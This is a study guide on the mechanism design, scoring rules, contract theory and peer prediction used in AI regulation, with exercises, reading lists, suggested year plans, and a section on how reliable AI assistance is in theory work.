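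The third foundation is games of incomplete information, in which players don't know one another's types. Copenhagen expects incoming students to be able to find equilibria in simple games of this kind "with minimal guidance", which is a good standard for anyone. Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown's *Multiagent Systems* is free online, and Martin Osborne's *An Introduction to Game Theory* is slower and has more examples.

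*Exercise.* Three companies bid for an audit slot, and the winner pays her own bid. Each company's value is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $100,000. Show that bidding two-thirds of one's value is an equilibrium, and compare the auditor's average income with that from a second-price auction. (It is $50,000 in both.)

### The core subjects

In mechanism design, a student should be able to prove the revelation principle, derive the Clarke and Groves payments, and identify which allocation rules can be paired with payments that make honest reporting each participant's best strategy. Students can start with the 35 pages that MIT OpenCourseWare assigns from *Microeconomic Theory*, by Andreu Mas-Colell, Michael Whinston and Jerry Green. Tilman Börgers's *An Introduction to the Theory of Mechanism Design* goes further. For a computer science treatment, Roughgarden, in *Incentives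 in Computer Science*, recommends his own *Twenty Lectures on Algorithmic Game Theory*.

*Exercise.* In Myerson's trade, change the seller's higher value from $80 to $60 and the buyer's lower value from $20 to $40. Can every worthwhile trade now take place? (Yes. The mediator gives an eager trader who meets a reluctant one a profit of between $25 and $40.)

Contract theory covers audits, fines and payment for research. The two standard texts are Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort's *The Theory of Incentives* (2002) and Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont's *Contract Theory* (2005). The University of St. Gallen's *Economics of Contracts* (2025), a doctoral course for spring 2026, still lists both. For AI audits, it is enough at first to solve a screening problem with two types of developer and a hidden-effort problem in which the developer can't pay large fines. The theory of *hard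 evidence*, which people can withhold but not fake, is also useful. Lipman (2025) begins a short doctoral course with it.

*Exercise.* Safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Seventy percent of developers hold a test result that proves their score, and the rest have none. The regulator can't tell who is hiding a result, and every developer wants the regulator's estimate of its score to be as high as possible. Who stays silent? (Those with no result, and those with scores below about 35.)

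Gneiting and Raftery (2007) is the central paper on scoring rules and elicitation. Mehta's computer science course at the University of Victoria, *Incentives and Machine Learning* (2026), assigns its opening sections in the second week. Wang and Yu's open tutorial slides, *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* (2026), give short proofs. A student who wants to do theory should be able to prove the tangent-line theorem in both directions. Wang and Yu also show that every decision problem yields a proper scoring rule, because a forecaster who receives the decision maker's payoff wants the decision to be based on the right probability.

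*Exercise.* Delaying a model costs society $10 million, and releasing a dangerous one costs $100 million. Turn this into a scoring rule. (In millions, a report of 10% or more scores −10 whatever happens. A lower report scores −100 if the model is dangerous and zero if it is safe. Honesty is a best report but not the only one.)

Studying prediction markets requires less new mathematics, because the main market maker is a scoring rule in another form. Waggoner's 2017 lecture notes, *Proper Scoring Rules and Prediction Markets*, cover both subjects. Mehta's class then spends two days on a paper by Jacob Abernethy and colleagues that uses convex optimisation to build market makers.

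*Exercise.* Program a logarithmic market maker for three outcomes, with b at $100 and equal opening prices. Let a thousand simulated traders loose on it and record the sponsor's worst loss. (It never exceeds 100 ln 3, or about $110.)

Peer prediction should come last because it draws on all the other core subjects. The original paper by Miller and colleagues is readable, and Lehmann's review shows how the later schemes relate to it. For each scheme, a student should be able to prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, and then find another equilibrium in which participants submit reports without reading what they are supposed to assess.

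*Exercise.* In the earlier safety-case example, reviewers found 45% of flawed cases adequate, and paying them to agree made them hide their doubts. How far would that 45% have to fall for agreement to reward honesty? (To about 41%.)

### Supporting subjects

Six more subjects keep a designer from solving the wrong problem. Most people need only a working knowledge of each.

- **Social choice** matters for treaties and for panels that vote. The *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* is free online. *Exercise:* five states want 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 inspections a year and have agreed to adopt the average proposal. What should the last state propose if the others are honest? (40.)
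- **Causal inference** separates what a policy does from what its adoption reveals. The first part of Miguel Hernán and James Robins's free *Causal Inference: What If* is enough. *Exercise:* in the earlier audit example, ordinary conditional forecasts gave 15.2% with audits and 6.3% without. Recover the true 7% and 10%. (Weight the dangerous and safe situations by 20% and 80% in both cases.)
- **Experimental economics** is for testing a mechanism on people. Healy's *ExpEcon Methods* explains how to pay participants, and *The Economics of Information* (2026), a master's course, teaches the theory alongside experiments. *Exercise:* how many people would it take to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in false reports from 40% to 20%? (About 80 in each of two groups, with one answer each.)
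- **Human judgement** is best learned by forecasting. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* introduces the research. Georgia Tech's *Structured Analytic Techniques and Cognitive Modeling* (2026) has students write down a probability, a reason, and one assumption or piece of evidence that might change their minds. *Exercise:* do this for 100 questions and check the results. (If 25 of the forecasts say 20%, anything from one to nine events is compatible with good calibration.)
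- **AI evaluation** tells a designer what a test result means. Dan Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* is free online, but published evaluation reports are more up to date. *Exercise:* run one small public benchmark on the same model with two harnesses and explain the difference.
- **AI law** changes too quickly for textbooks, so it is better to read a whole statute. *Exercise:* find three incidents that would resolve the billion-dollar question Yes but fall outside the Illinois act's definition of catastrophic risk.

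### Economics and computer science courses

Courses with similar names can teach different things. Economists usually assume that the designer knows the probability of each type and look for the mechanism that does best on average. Computer scientists more often look for a guarantee that holds whatever the types are, and want an algorithm that runs in reasonable time.

Suppose an auditor offers one slot to one company at a take-it-or-leave-it price. An economist who knows that the slot is equally likely to be worth any amount up to $100,000 to the company would charge $50,000, which earns $25,000 on average. A computer scientist who knows only that the slot is worth between $1,000 and $128,000 to the company might pick a price at random from $1,000, $2,000, $4,000 and so on, doubling up to $64,000. That earns on average at least a fourteenth of what the slot is worth to the company, whatever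 that amount is.

| Method | Average income if values are spread evenly up to $100,000 | Average income if the value is $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of $50,000 | $25,000 | $0 |
| Random price | $10,300 | $9,000 |

The syllabuses reflect this split. Columbia University's *Advanced Micro Analysis II* (2026), an economics course, covers optimal pricing, optimal auctions and mechanisms that run over time. Mehta covers auctions in about a week, then spends much of February on algorithms that learn to play games. *Algorithmic Game Theory* at TIFR, an Indian research institute, requires algorithms, linear programming and complexity theory for some lectures, while St. Gallen requires first-year doctoral microeconomics. It also helps to check how much of an economics course is about matching. Half of Columbia's course covers matching problems, such as assigning pupils to schools, where no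 money changes hands. Little of that applies to forecasting or audits.

Work on AI needs both traditions. Regulators rarely know how developers' costs or risks are distributed, so a contract designed to be optimal may rest on wrong assumptions about them. But a guarantee of a fourteenth would be of little use to a finance ministry. Wang and Yu describe a compromise for scoring rules. The sponsor lists several things a forecaster's research might reveal, and an algorithm finds the payment rule that gives the forecaster the strongest incentive to do the research in the worst of those cases. I expect similar compromises to suit audit rules, because a regulator can often name a few plausible cost estimates but can't say how likely each one is.

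### How much preparation a project needs

Few projects need the whole curriculum, and a coauthor can supply some of it.

| Project | Minimum preparation | What a colleague can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Running a forecasting panel | Probability, scoring rules, human judgement, experimental economics, and enough law and AI to write clear questions | Proofs and contract theory |
| Proving a result about a new scoring rule | Probability, convex analysis and scoring rules, plus hidden effort if forecasters have to do research | Law and AI evaluation |
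| Designing a regulatory mechanism | Games, mechanism design, contract theory, statistical testing and the relevant statute | Experiments |
| Advising a government | Causal inference, law, AI evaluation, and the ability to check a theorem's assumptions | New theorems |

Regulatory design is the most demanding of these. Singh and colleagues' result combines the revelation principle, the geometry of convex sets and hypothesis testing, and a designer who didn't know all three would probably have missed that a checklist can be unenforceable. Advising requires less mathematics but broader knowledge. For example, an adviser has to notice when the experts lack the common prior that the truth serum depends on.

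### Two ways to spend a year

Each three-month block below is about as much work as the Copenhagen course, or 16 hours a week.

| Months | Mathematically trained, new to policy | Policy scholar, new to formal theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Games of incomplete information and mechanism design | Probability, a review of calculus, and writing proofs |
| 4–6 | Scoring rules, prediction markets and peer prediction, with simulations | Games, simple auctions, and contracts with two types |
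| 7–9 | Contract theory, causal inference, social choice, AI law and evaluation | Scoring rules, prediction markets and causal inference |
| 10–12 | Experimental economics and a small experiment | Peer prediction, experimental economics, and a trial panel with 20 questions |

From the first month, the mathematician should also write one AI policy question a week, with full resolution rules, and forecast it. She should do this alongside the theory, because someone who has tried to define "AI-caused" will read a theorem about a binary outcome differently. She can fill gaps in probability or convex analysis along the way. By the end of the year she should be able to attempt a theoretical paper and tell whether a regulator could use the result.

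The policy scholar's main risk is giving up in the first three months. The Brown University lecture notes by Oyakawa, Pane and colleagues include separate help sessions on probability, proof techniques and linear programming. *Economics of Incentives for Policy and Politics* (Fagandini, 2026) applies basic models to public policy, so it goes well with the second block. She should work through one short proof a week without looking at the answer. After a year of this, she usually won't be able to prove a new theorem, but she should be able to run a panel, test a mechanism on paper, and give theorists help that many of them never get, by telling them exactly which assumption fails in a real agency.

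### What AI assistance changes

AI can now do much of the algebra in a theory paper, but it also produces convincing proofs of false claims. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) gave AI systems a mechanism-design problem about university grades and organised the work in three ways. In the first, one model wrote a proof and nobody checked it. In the second, a model from another company tried to refute each claim, and Koren judged its objections. In the third, AI agents worked like a research team, and an AI reviewer had to approve each part.

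The team developed a peer-prediction scheme to reward honest grading. It scored each grader's report against a figure calculated from other data, but that figure was statistically independent of what the grader had seen. Her observation therefore didn't help her predict it, and her best report was the average she would have expected in advance. In the case the agents checked, that constant report scored higher (−1.130) than honest grading (−1.348). The AI reviewer rejected the scheme. A regulator would make the same mistake if it scored a reviewer's verdict on one safety case against a colleague's verdict on an unrelated one.

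The critic in the second method caught three false claims, including one that the payments would balance. It also raised many wrong objections, so a person still had to check the algebra. The unchecked proof looked the most finished of the three. Koren's evidence comes from one problem with one person supervising, and he warns that he has not verified the mathematics. A student can still copy the most useful part by calculating what a constant report earns under any new payment rule before trusting it.

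Toda (2026), in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, tested AI models on four published papers with errors he had helped to identify or correct. One was a 1985 paper by Jean Tirole with more than 2,000 citations. Every model's first answer was that its faulty result was correct or essentially correct. Once Toda pointed to the weak step, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced a valid counterexample. On another paper, the same model found the error in response to his first question, but the correction had been in print since 2023 and may have been in the training data. The models were from spring 2026, and later ones may need less help.

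AI has also extended sound results. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), Song Zuo and David Woodruff describe using Google's Gemini to extend a version of the revelation principle from bids that are fractions to bids that can be any real number. Gemini's first proofs were rough, and the researchers got a rigorous one by choosing among drafts and giving further guidance.

Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, may make checking more reliable. *EconCSLib* (2026) uses AI to help translate research in economics and computation into Lean. But Lean can't verify that a theorem's assumptions describe AI developers. *pAI-Econ-claude* (2026), a system for developing economic theory, keeps people involved because a formally coherent model can still rest on the wrong assumptions.

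This makes the foundations more valuable to a student. She needs probability to see that a score independent of her observation can't reward honesty, and fluent algebra won't make up for missing that. Teachers disagree about whether students should use AI. Copenhagen allows it in its exam if students explain how they used it, while *People, Society, and Algorithms* (Wang, 2025) bans it. A student working alone might solve each exercise unaided, then ask a model to look for flaws in the solution.

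### Problems small enough for a first paper

*Scoring against an unreliable panel.* A resolution panel's mistakes move a forecaster's best report away from her true belief. Wang and Yu describe *surrogate scoring*, which corrects the payment when the sponsor knows the panel's error rates, but a sponsor would have to guess them. Suppose, as before, that the forecaster believes an incident has a 10% chance, and that the panel misses 20% of real incidents and reports an incident 5% of the time when none occurred. If the sponsor gets the first rate right but believes the second is 3%, the forecaster's best report is 12.3%. If the sponsor believes it is 8%, her best report is 6.3%. A first paper could find the payment rule that minimizes this distortion when the sponsor knows only a range for each error rate. This work requires convex analysis and scoring rules.

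*Honesty about very small probabilities.* The Pittsburgh urn experiment didn't test probabilities near those of an AI disaster. A student could repeat it with chances of 1% and 0.1%, and compare the usual slider with a box where people type odds such as 1 in 300. If showing people their exact chances of winning had as large an effect as in the original, about 80 people per group would be enough to detect it. However, rarer events may change the kinds of errors people make as well as how often they make them.

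*Reciprocal scoring with two ordinary panels.* The 2021 test of reciprocal scoring did not test what happens when two ordinary panels predict each other's forecasts and neither earns anything for being right. A controlled trial could use questions that resolve within a month to check whether the panels stay close to the truth or settle on a shared guess. Lehmann calls for larger tests and for mechanisms that participants can understand, and reciprocal scoring can be explained in one sentence.

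*Licences for rival developers.* Singh and colleagues assume that what one company earns doesn't depend on what others do. Suppose a licence costs $15 million, a strict test passes a good system 20% of the time, and the market is worth $100 million. A company on its own expects to earn $20 million, which is more than the fee, so it enters. If it expects to share the market equally with a rival, it expects only $10 million and stays out, although its system is just as good. A first paper could take the case of two companies and work out how the fee should depend on the number that enter, and whether the regulator can still keep bad systems out if one leaves.
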